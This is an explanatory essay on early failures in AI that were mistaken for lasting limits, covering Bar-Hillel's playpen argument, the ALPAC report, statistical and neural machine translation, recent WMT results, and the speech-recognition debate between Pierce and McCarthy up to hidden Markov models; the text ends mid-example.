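# Early Failures in Artificial Intelligence That Were Taken for Lasting Limits

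## What does it mean to mistake a failure for a limit?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people do by thinking, such as translating a text, following speech or playing chess. AI programs have often disappointed, and some experts who studied these failures concluded that machines would never do the tasks well. One was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in machine translation. His paper *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) discusses the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a little story about a boy and his toy box. He asserted that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that this pen is a playpen, because readers work it out from knowing the sizes of things.

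Machines now correctly interpret the word "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence. In February 2026 a blogger put the sentence to Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. The Universe of Discourse's *Language models imply world models* (2026) records Claude's answer that the pen was probably a playpen or an animal pen, since a box would not fit inside a writing pen. The blogger conceded that Claude may have learned this answer from texts about Bar-Hillel, because the example is famous. But Claude also dealt sensibly with a new puzzle about the word "suit", and Farrell reports that two well-known translation engines also choose a pen of plausible size.

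### Four kinds of negative verdict

Bar-Hillel's conclusion is a *negative verdict*, a published conclusion that machines cannot do some task. "Cannot" here may mean any of four things, which people often confuse.

The mildest claim about a failure is that AI cannot do the task yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts, lists tasks that most experts think general-purpose AI "cannot perform", including household work by robots and mathematics that needs novel insight. The list described the systems of late 2025, and its compilers expected further progress. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved long-open conjectures, so the entry on mathematics no longer held. That doesn't make the entry a mistake, because it only described what AI could do at the time.

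Another kind of claim is that a particular method cannot do a task. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a learning machine with only one layer of adjustable connections can recognise only a narrow range of patterns. The result still stands, but it never applied to machines with more layers. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that extra layers removed the limitation, though researchers then had to find out how to train them.

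A verdict can also be about money, when a machine does the job passably but not at a worthwhile price. ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on translation, made largely this argument in 1966. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee assumed that people needed twice as long to read raw machine output as to read a good human translation, and from this it calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The result of such a calculation changes with wages, computer prices and the quality of the output.

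"Not by any digital computer" is the strongest of the four, and a single success refutes it. Bar-Hillel's "existing or imaginable" is a claim of this kind. Yet a page earlier he had called fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future", which is only a long-term "not yet", and he advised letting machines do part of the work and having a person correct the result. The weaker claim has held up much better than the stronger one in the same short text.

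Readers can also turn a narrow finding into the strong verdict themselves. Suppose that in 1980 an engineer at a post office tests a program that reads handwritten postcodes by comparing each digit with a set of stored shapes. It gets seven digits in ten right. The engineer writes that shape matching, at the camera's present resolution, makes too many errors to pay for itself. The head of department passes this on as "shape matching can't read handwriting". A trade journal prints "Computers cannot read handwriting", and ten years later a lecturer tells students why reading takes human understanding. Nobody has lied, but the head of department left out the cost, the journal left out the method, and the lecturer left out the date. In reality, Bell Labs began training a different sort of program on digits from the US Postal Service in the mid-1980s, and in 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the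 resulting technology into machines that read cheques.

Something similar happened to the ALPAC report. The committee wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". According to Hutchins, the general public and other scientists took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless.

The habit persists in current research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers that test AI systems of the kind behind ChatGPT. They estimated that about 52 percent of the abstracts present their conclusions as findings about "AI" in general, although the researchers had tested particular models. A doctor or a regulator can therefore take a study of one cheap model, with its optional features switched off, as evidence of what AI can do. The estimate concerns only wording and includes favourable as well as unfavourable conclusions.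 Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments on newer models, so they could not say how many of the general statements are false.

### Three ways of building the systems

How far a failure generalizes to other programs depends a good deal on how people built the program that failed. Three approaches to building AI programs have led the field at different times.

A *symbolic program* uses rules and facts that people write out. To resolve the ambiguity in Bar-Hillel's sentence, a programmer might enter the usual sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens, and add a rule that a container must be larger than its contents. The expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s were symbolic programs, applying if-then rules that programmers had obtained from human specialists. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) found that symbolic research was cited more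 often than research on its main rival, neural networks, from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s.

In *statistical learning*, the programmer fits the program's behaviour to many examples instead of writing rules about the subject. In the 1970s, for instance, speech researchers at IBM used a large body of English text, much of it from about 100 million words of legal documents, to estimate how likely each word is to follow another. They then used those probabilities to guess which word a speaker had meant. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research, and they led the field until the 2010s.

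A *neural network* also learns from examples, so it is strictly a kind of statistical learning, but it has its own history. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the original model of 1943, a unit multiplies each incoming signal *x* by the strength *w* of its connection, adds up the products, and switches on if the total *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … exceeds a threshold. Training means repeatedly comparing the network's output with the desired output and adjusting the strengths slightly to reduce the error.

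Neural networks attracted much attention in the late 1950s, lost it in the 1960s, and began a slow return in 1986, when three researchers publicised a way of training several layers together. Historians disagree about when neural networks took the lead. Cardon and colleagues use citations to date it to the mid-1990s, while Haigh follows the journalist Cade Metz in holding that the networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. Much of the difference may arise because the citation count compares neural networks only with symbolic work and leaves out other statistical methods. Few dispute their lead after 2012, when a network named AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

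*Language models*, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that developers first train to predict text, using huge amounts of it, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language model writes by choosing a next word, adding it to the text so far, and choosing again. In symbolic AI, people coded knowledge explicitly, but nobody types a fact like the size of a playpen into a language model. Its knowledge is spread across the strengths of the network's connections, as Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM. A conclusion about what programmers could write down by hand therefore doesn't automatically apply to language models, even when the task is the same.

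### Arguing from failure and arguing from proof

In an essay on whether machines can think, the mathematician Turing (1950) answered two quite different sorts of argument for a limit.

One such mistake is to judge what machines could ever do by the machines people have already seen. Turing collected claims that a machine would never have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, or enjoy strawberries and cream, and said that people usually offered no support for them. He suspected that people generalise unconsciously from the thousands of machines they have seen, each good for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and conclude that machines must be like that. He thought many of those shortcomings came from how little the machines could store. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that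 learning French is silly.

If competent people have tried hard and failed, that is a reason to expect the next similar attempt to fail too. But to conclude that every machine will fail, we must also assume that the machines tested so far are typical in the respect that matters, and the failures can't show that they are.

The other sort of argument is a mathematical proof. Turing himself had proved in the 1930s that there are questions no computing machine can answer in general. A modern version of the proof starts by assuming that a program H can take any program, with any input, and correctly determine whether it will ever stop running. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is "it stops", and stops if H's answer is "it runs for ever". When D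 is given its own text, its behaviour makes either answer false, so H cannot exist.

This proof assumes nothing about typical machines. It covers every program anyone will ever write, including language models, as *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) points out in discussing what such models can verify. But it only rules out a program that is right about *all* programs, so a program can still be right about a great many. Turing added that a question one machine cannot answer correctly may be easy for another, and that nobody had shown human minds to be free of similar limits.

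Newer proofs need the same care. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) contains a theorem that for any set of language models a computer could list, there is a computable function, taken as the true answers, that every model in the set gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs this function to disagree with each model in turn. So no such model is free of error on every conceivable subject. The theorem does not show how often a model errs on the questions people ask it, since infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of infinitely many inputs.

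Bar-Hillel called his paper a demonstration, but the crucial step in its argument rested on his observation that there was "so far no serious proposal" for making a machine draw the inferences a reader draws.

### Real limits, immature capabilities and under-elicited capabilities

When a machine fails a test, the failure can have at least three explanations.

A *real limit* is a barrier that remains even when methods, hardware, data and testing all improve. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

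An *immature capability* is an ability that current systems lack but can gain through better methods, more data or more computing power. Transcribing continuous speech was one in the 1970s, and by the end of the 1990s home computers could do it well enough to be useful.

An *under-elicited capability* is an ability that a system has but that the test failed to bring out. *Elicitation* means getting a system to show its best performance, through instructions, examples, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) raised a language model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent by placing "Let's think step by step" before its answer.

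The model was the same in both runs, so the lower score was a poor measure of what it could do. But the added sentence brought no reliable gain on two sets of common-sense questions, so a low score does not always mean that the model has a hidden ability. Hidden abilities are also harder to distinguish from immature ones than the definitions suggest, because further training counts as elicitation, and enough of it may create an ability that developers believe they are uncovering.

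Mistaking a failure for a limit means treating an immature or under-elicited capability as a real limit. The founders of AI made the opposite mistake, treating hard problems as ones that a little more work would solve. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the most prominent founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) and concludes that the boosters were wrong and that their critics "were not always right".

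People remember the two mistakes unequally. Writers retell the story of the box and the pen because machines now handle the sentence, and most of the famous negative verdicts are famous because they failed. Cases chosen for that reason can show how a verdict goes wrong but not how often, because they leave out the verdicts that held up. For example, writers rarely mention that anyone who said in 1960 that Simon's machines would not arrive by 1985 was right.

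## Why was machine translation judged impossible?

On 7 January 1954, in New York, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the printer typed out English within seconds. The program had 250 words and six rules for choosing between possible meanings or changing word order. For example, Russian puts the two words for "major general" in the opposite order, and codes in the dictionary entries made the program swap them.

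The demonstrators had picked sentences the program could handle. Nearly all of the dozen or so examples in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) are about fuel and explosives, for example "TNT is prepared from coal" and "They prepare ammonite". Still, the English was readable, and Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

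Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* that the demonstration proved nothing to the experts but turned translation into "a battlefield of international prestige", and that the Soviet Union joined in on a large scale. Funding followed, and Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the field grew from about three full-time researchers and annual spending of ten thousand dollars in mid-1952 to between 200 and 250 people and three million dollars by the end of 1958.

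### The argument from the playpen

Bar-Hillel visited nearly all the American machine translation groups in late 1958 and thought that some of them were fooling themselves. One Georgetown team claimed that its method translated Russian chemistry papers automatically and well. He replied that within a week of the method's publication, anyone who tried could find a sentence in a chemistry text that would defeat it. Erwin Reifler in Seattle believed that the remaining linguistic problems would be solved before long for a number of important languages. Bar-Hillel correctly judged that these claims were far too optimistic.

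But he also believed he had "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic high-quality translation was out of reach, "not only in the near future but altogether". By high quality he meant that the uncorrected output would be as good as the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. The demonstration is the argument about the box and the pen, in an appendix to his survey.

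Bar-Hillel's argument starts from the sentence "The box was in the pen". Someone translating it into a language with separate words for writing pens and playpens has to pick one. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had proposed that a word's meaning becomes clear if you look at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers. A machine could process the whole story the sentence comes from, about John and his toy box, and still have no means of choosing, because the story doesn't mention the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, which a human reader already knows.

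Bar-Hillel's colleagues always suggested giving the machine that knowledge. He said this would mean equipping it with "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious plan for making a machine do the same.

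The argument therefore rests on the premises that choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge of the world and that no machine can have such knowledge in a usable form.

The first claim has held up well. If anything, it was too weak, since Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that a program must reason about sizes as well as know them. A program could choose the right meaning without doing either by linking the word "toy" with playpens, but Bar-Hillel answered that such shortcuts can fail. A rule that chooses the writing pen whenever the word "inkstand" is nearby will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

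An article he had published seven years earlier shows how the second premise failed. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate automatic translation would need "storage capacities of trillions of bits", programs that improved by learning, or a combination of the two. He considered both remote. Translation systems now have both. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, includes test results for Mistral Large 3, a language model with 675 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, a common format, these numbers take up about 11 trillion bits, and training determined all of them.

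Bar-Hillel wrote in his 1960 survey that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would never consistently translate well. That claim still stands. Two years later, though, he dismissed speculation about learning machines for translation as premature. He had identified the solution but thought it too distant to change his conclusion.

Bar-Hillel's tone had hardened by the time of his 1962 article in the Times Literary Supplement. He reported that it seemed "quite certain" to a growing minority, including himself, that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He called complete automation "wholly utopian". His new example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". A physicist can usually tell whether the protons are slow too, and Bar-Hillel held that no counterpart of the physicist's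 background knowledge "could conceivably stand at the disposal of computers". His evidence was no stronger than in 1960, when he had written "altogether" but had also referred to the foreseeable future.

### What he said about statistics

Bar-Hillel also warned his colleagues against the method that eventually worked. Several groups wanted to count how often each Russian word had each English translation and print the most frequent one wherever grammar didn't determine the choice. Bar-Hillel told them never to let a machine decide "on purely frequential reasons", even if the counts were reliable. He was equally unenthusiastic about groups that wanted to work out grammar afresh from large collections of text, since existing grammar books already drew on far more text than any of them could analyse.

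One of his reasons still holds. If a machine guesses at every doubtful word, its output will be smooth and grammatical, and readers will find few clues to the roughly 5 percent of sentences that are wrong. He preferred clumsy output that listed the possible translations for a human editor to choose from. Today's systems produce the smooth text he feared, and a fluent mistranslation is harder to notice than a garbled one.

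He was also right that early success misled people about how much work remained. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, because many of its words have several translations. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four. Only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions remain, and the job looks nearly done. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy". He wrote that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". The next fifty years supported his claim about effort. His only argument that a few percent would remain out of reach was the pen argument, which depends on the encyclopedia being impossible.

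In 1971, the US-funded *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* took up the question again. It drew on 20 consultants and examined whether such translation was a legitimate research goal, given the likely progress in linguistics and computing. Bar-Hillel, who contributed some reflections, remained sceptical of full automation at high quality, but he now stressed that quality depends on who is reading and why, so a translation too poor for one user may suit another. This shifts the discussion from machines' abilities to users' needs, and is much milder than "wholly utopian".

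### What the ALPAC committee examined

For about a decade, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded translation research, mostly in order to read Russian. In 1964 they had a committee, ALPAC, set up under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories who would later attack speech recognition as well. ALPAC considered little besides the government's need for translations, and it found no shortage. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator. One government translation service had 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government was spending about $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million over ten years on trying to mechanise it. Hutchins thinks the research cost closer to $12 or $13 million, because the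 $20 million included computer equipment and work with little connection to translation.

The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran an experiment to measure translation quality. He took six English translations of a Russian book called *Machine and Thought*, three by people and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the sentences for clarity on a scale from 1 to 9. Each student saw only one version of any sentence. To measure accuracy, Carroll then showed them a careful translation of the same sentence and asked how much it added to what they had understood. The more it added, the less accurate the first version was. Eighteen readers of Russian did the same with the original text.

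The students gave the human translations average clarity scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Some machine sentences still scored higher than some human ones. On Carroll's scale, a 5 meant that the general idea was "intelligible only after considerable study". The six translations ranked in almost the same order for accuracy, and also when readers of Russian rated them.

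Samples of machine output in the report explain the scores. Given a list of plants that included the Russian word *luk*, two of the four systems printed "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader, although the other items were wheat, peas and carrots. One of those two also rendered the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", and another system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". These errors come from ordinary scientific prose and are of the same kind as Bar-Hillel's pen example, which suggests that his example was less unusual than it looks.

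ALPAC then worked out whether unedited machine output could save money. In its formula,

*S* = *C*ₕ − *C*ₘ − *W* × *N* × (*T*ₘ − *T*ₕ),

*S* is the saving per 1,000 Russian words, *C*ₕ and *C*ₘ are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is a reader's hourly pay, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*ₘ and *T*ₕ are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee used costs of $21.60 for human translation and $7.63 for machine translation, hourly pay of $10, and reading times of 0.16 hours for the machine version and 0.08 hours for the human one. With one reader, machine translation saves $13.17. Each additional reader reduces the saving by 80 cents, so machine translation saves money with up to 17 readers and loses money with 18 or more. One agency distributed 175 copies of about 90% of its translations.

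The result depends heavily on the reading times. ALPAC took the doubling from Carroll's experiment, in which raters timed themselves reading and rating single sentences, a different task from reading an article. The report also cites a test by the American Institutes for Research in which people read raw machine output only 21 percent more slowly. If each reader needs 21 percent more time, the break-even point moves from 17 readers to about 83. Human translation is still preferable for a document with 175 readers. The same test also found comprehension 25 to 29 percent lower, which the formula leaves out. ALPAC's conclusion was probably right for most government documents, but by a much smaller margin than the printed figures suggest.

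The Air Force paid more for machine translations that people had corrected ($36 per 1,000 Russian words) than for work by outside translators ($33).

### From "not worth buying" to "impossible"

ALPAC did not conclude that machines could never translate. It defined machine translation as producing useful text from a foreign original without any human help, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of this. It conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden breakthrough, though it thought one very unlikely. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that the existing output was useless without correction, but he was "convinced that we will some day reach the point" where automatic translation would be feasible and economical. The committee wanted computer research on language to continue "in the name of science",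 and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for it.

Readers could easily miss these qualifications. The whole economic argument depends on the word "useful", and without it the sentence says flatly that there is no prospect of machine translation. Bar-Hillel had already used the word "never" in print. The funding agencies then stopped paying for most of the research, and outsiders probably inferred from this that machine translation was impossible. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

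Hutchins also criticizes the report itself. ALPAC compared the output of general-purpose systems, on texts they had not been prepared for, with the hand-picked sentences of 1954, and remarked that the older output was more readable. Two of the four systems were still experimental, which the report didn't mention. In a trial of correcting machine output, eight translators found this harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main text quotes one unhappy translator at length. Hutchins's most serious criticism is that the committee considered only what US agencies and scientists needed from Russian, and ignored businesses and countries that had to work in several languages every day. Officials in Canada or Belgium would probably not have concluded, as the committee did, that there was no emergency in translation.

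Still, Hutchins agrees with ALPAC's main point that the quality of the translations was "undoubtedly poor" and didn't seem to justify the money. He thinks the committee was also right to recommend computer aids for translators and more basic research.

### Learning to translate from examples

Around 1990 a group at IBM began applying the statistical method it had used for speech to translation. The researchers estimated probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French.

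They treated translation as if a message had passed through a noisy channel. To put an English phrase *s* into French, imagine that the writer had a French phrase *t* in mind and that some interference turned it into English. The task is to recover the most probable *t*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *t* given *s* is *P*(*t*) × *P*(*s* | *t*) / *P*(*s*). Since *P*(*s*) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and look for

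*t̂* = argmax *P*(*t*) × *P*(*s* | *t*),

where "argmax" means the *t* that makes the product largest. *P*(*t*) measures how likely the phrase is in French, and the program can estimate it from French text alone. *P*(*s* | *t*) measures how likely the French phrase is to turn into this particular English one, and comes from the parallel texts. Nobody had marked which word in them corresponds to which. The program begins by treating all pairings within a pair of sentences as equally likely, counts which pairings recur across the whole collection, raises their probabilities, and repeats the count with the new values.

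Take the phrase "in the pen". French has *stylo* for the writing pen and *parc* for the playpen, but *parc* usually means a park. With invented but reasonable numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate *t* | *P*(*t*) | *P*("in the pen" given *t*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dans le stylo* | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 0.00000005 |
| *dans le parc* | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.0000002 |

The playpen translation, which is correct, scores four times as high as the other. But it scores higher only because French speakers write about being in the park far more often than about being inside a pen. The early models estimated *P*(*t*) from runs of two or three words, so they would also choose the playpen for "The ink was in the pen", where it is wrong. Bar-Hillel's objection to deciding by frequency was sound for this kind of statistics. The models were useful anyway, because most words in most sentences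 are easier to translate than "pen", and because better results needed only more text and faster computers. Google opened its free translation service on this basis in 2006.

In 2014 researchers in Montreal and at Google trained single neural networks to do the whole job of translation. Such a network turns each word of the original into a list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the surrounding words, so that "pen" near "ink" gets different numbers from "pen" near "toy box". Another part writes the translation word by word. In the Montreal design, it also recalculates, for each new word, how much weight to give every word of the original. Probabilities still decide the output, but they are now the probabilities of a word given everything around it, which is close to what Weaver proposed in 1949.

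These networks still learned only from translated text, which is in limited supply. Language models learn from text of every kind, most of it never translated, and that text includes information about playpens, toy boxes and the sizes of things. It is more or less the universal encyclopedia, and people had already been writing it for each other.

### How well machines translate now

Most of the public evidence comes from WMT, a conference that runs a yearly translation contest. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) described the best translations from English into Spanish as close to flawless. Human translations reached the top group in seven of the eleven language pairs, so at least one machine ranked above them in the other four. The organisers nevertheless included "MT is Not Solved Yet" in the paper's subtitle.

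Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues then made the test harder for 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that they deliberately selected difficult texts, gave the systems whole documents, and had professional annotators check the results for half of the 30 language pairs. *North Small Translate* describes an older test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 contest.

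Many entrants in the 2026 contest used language models as parts of a larger procedure. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had models write several drafts of each passage, compare the drafts in pairs and keep the one with the most votes. On the previous year's texts, this gave clearly better translations than scoring each draft separately.

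*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how an automatic judge scored people and machines in 21 language pairs. Machine translations that a person had post-edited came first on average, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked in the middle, below general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5. Bar-Hillel had recommended combining machine and editor in 1953, but he thought machines would never approach the standard of a qualified translator working alone. The automatic judge may be biased toward certain kinds of polish, and only human judges can tell whether the translations from scratch were really worse. Even so, this ranking and the human evaluation of 2024 together largely refute his claim about the limits of machines.

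The contests are also better evidence than the success of Claude and other systems with the famous pen sentence, because translating whole documents well requires resolving hundreds of ambiguities that no one has written about.

Small languages remain a weak point because systems that learn from text have little of it to learn from. The organiser's announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), added Northern Sámi and two minority languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian, to the contest. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes teams that gave their language models dictionaries or explicit grammar for such languages. One entry for Northern Sámi combined dictionaries and translation rules, much as the groups of the 1950s did. The organisers of a related contest subtitled their findings "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots".

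The old verdicts did not cover literary translation. Bar-Hillel said he was not qualified to discuss it, and ALPAC only thought machines "probably inappropriate" for it. Literary translation is also hard to test. The WMT25 annotators mostly marked the passages that contained errors, but a translated novel can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice.

Other difficulties come from the languages themselves. Turkish uses the same pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", and a 2026 study examined how often translation systems turn it into "he" by default. When the Turkish text gives no hint, even a human translator with a complete encyclopedia would have to guess or ask the author.

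## Why was speech recognition judged hopeless?

In 1952 three engineers at Bell Laboratories built Audrey, a machine that recognised digits spoken into a telephone. Its circuits filled a six-foot rack, and a lamp lit up beside the digit it recognised, according to *Automatic speech recognition*, a history by the transcription company Sonix. Davis, Biddulph and Balashek (1952) reported in *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* that it was 97 to 99 percent accurate for a single speaker. The engineers had to analyse each new speaker's voice and adjust the circuits before that person could use it.

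The programs of 1969 could recognise more words but still worked best for a voice they had trained on. In *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*, Vicens (1969) reported about 95 percent accuracy for one speaker on a list of 54 words, and 92 percent on 561 words and short sentences. Each item on the longer list took 16 or 17 seconds. By the end of that year his supervisor at Stanford, Raj Reddy, had a program that recognised 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy.

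Most of these tests used words spoken one at a time. In ordinary speech people leave no gaps between words, so a program also has to work out where each word begins and ends. "How are you" is one word of one syllable by the purely acoustic definitions in Vicens's thesis.

### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had chaired ALPAC, attacked the whole field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a two-page letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He argued mainly that people don't identify each sound or even each word, but "have a general sense of what a conversation is about" and guess the rest. Furui (2015), a retrospective with the same title, retells one of his examples. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Both hear the same sounds, so the native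 speakers must be relying on more than the sounds.

Pierce concluded that a general phonetic typewriter, a machine that types whatever people say, was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of language "comparable to those of a native speaker ...". In the letter's abstract, he made the milder claim that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away".

In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, a defence of several forgotten critics, Church (2007) argues that most replies to Pierce never dealt with two of his other complaints. The first was that nobody could judge the results, because each accuracy figure came with its own conditions and fell sharply when these changed. The second was that matching patterns of sound was a clever deception rather than science. Pierce compared it with ELIZA, a 1960s program that seemed to converse like a therapist but mostly rephrased people's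 own sentences.

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and ran the Stanford laboratory where Reddy had built his recogniser, drafted a reply in November 1969. He conceded half of the main argument, that speakers often leave sounds out and that typing what they said in standard English often requires understanding it. But he gave four reasons to continue the research. Nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone. A rough phonetic transcript might be useful even with mistakes. When people talk to a computer about a particular job, the job limits what they can sensibly say, and the program can use those limits. And research on meaning was advancing, if slowly, and its results could be added to speech recognition later.

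Pierce saw little need for speech recognition because he thought keyboards worked well enough, and he compared talking to a computer with steering a car by reins. McCarthy answered that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type. Pierce also saw no economic use for 95 percent accuracy on a small vocabulary. McCarthy agreed that this was not good enough, but thought speech might become useful for narrow jobs, such as giving commands to a computer, with a few years' work, computers ten times as powerful, and a screen showing the words the computer had recognized.

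The rest of the exchange was mostly about the researchers' character. Pierce wrote that most of them behaved like "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers". McCarthy disagreed, though he admitted that he had done no survey and that many published results were obscure. He could not answer the charge that people chose the subject for its glamour and funding, because Pierce had offered no evidence for it. McCarthy also suspected that Pierce, who had already stopped such work at Bell Labs, was really writing for the people who funded research elsewhere.

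McCarthy's first point was the important one. Pierce had shown that listeners use context, but he supported the claim that a machine would need *all* of a native speaker's knowledge only with anecdotes and a passage from the psychologist William James. Nobody had measured how well a machine could recognize speech with a small part of that knowledge.

### The ARPA programme and Harpy

In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, started a five-year programme on understanding speech. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the programme's targets came from discussions with a group of experts. ARPA had asked them whether they could build a system in three years that knew 10,000 words, coped with noise and any number of speakers, and processed speech as fast as people spoke. They said no, but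 thought there was a good chance of success in five years with 1,000 words, a good microphone and an artificial grammar restricting what people could say.

Early experiments in the programme tested Pierce's premise on people. Experts tried to read sentences from spectrograms, which show how the energy at each pitch changes over time. From these alone, they got about a quarter of the individual sounds wrong, even though they could list alternatives. Then a computer listed the vocabulary words that fitted their partial readings, and the experts used their own sense of what would make a sentence. They identified 96 percent of the words this way, and nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions between "a" and "the". Pierce was right that the sound alone doesn't determine the words, but the experiment could not show whether a machine could supply the missing knowledge, since people had supplied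 it.

Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets in September 1976. Its builders combined the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into one large network in which every path was a permitted sentence. As the sound came in, Harpy followed many paths at once and kept only those that scored nearly as well as the best. This method, called beam search, stopped the number of paths from growing exponentially.

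In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy compared the results with the targets. The agency had asked for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and Harpy, which looked up documents, had 1,011. It misinterpreted 5 percent of the requests, against a limit of 10 percent, and got 3 percent of the words wrong. It needed roughly a tenth of the computing that the plan had allowed. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

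Harpy did not refute Pierce, because it could only recognise sentences that its grammar allowed, and he had left open whether more limited uses of voice might be worthwhile. It also had the fragility he had complained about. On strings of digits, it got 2 percent of the words wrong with templates made for the speaker's own voice, 7 percent with general templates for 20 speakers, and as much as 11 percent over the telephone. At five dollars a sentence, it was also far from the economic application he had asked for.

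McCarthy's third point had held up, since restricting the task replaced much of the general knowledge that a human listener uses. Reddy then overreached too. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) recounts his 1976 prediction that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. It took longer, though the eventual systems cost far less.

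### How word probabilities replace understanding

Harpy's single network came from Dragon, which James Baker first demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Both networks contained a grammar, but Dragon's also gave a probability to each step along a path, a feature Harpy left out. Baker based Dragon on a *hidden Markov model*, which treats a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each stage of its pronunciation. The program cuts the recording into short slices, typically one every ten milliseconds, and assumes that each slice came from one of the states. Between one slice and the next, the speaker either stays in the same state or moves on. The states are "hidden" because the program can observe only the sound.

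Take the word "ice", with one state for the vowel and one for the *s*, and suppose that the program sorts slices into only two types, voiced and hissing. The vowel state produces a voiced slice with probability 0.8 and a hissing one with probability 0.2. The *s* state produces a voiced slice with probability 0.1 and a hissing one with probability 0.9. The chance of staying in a state is 0.6 and the chance of moving on is 0.4. If the recording goes voiced, voiced, hissing, the speaker can have got through the word in two ways:

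- vowel, vowel, *s*: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.138
- vowel, *s*, *s*: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.017

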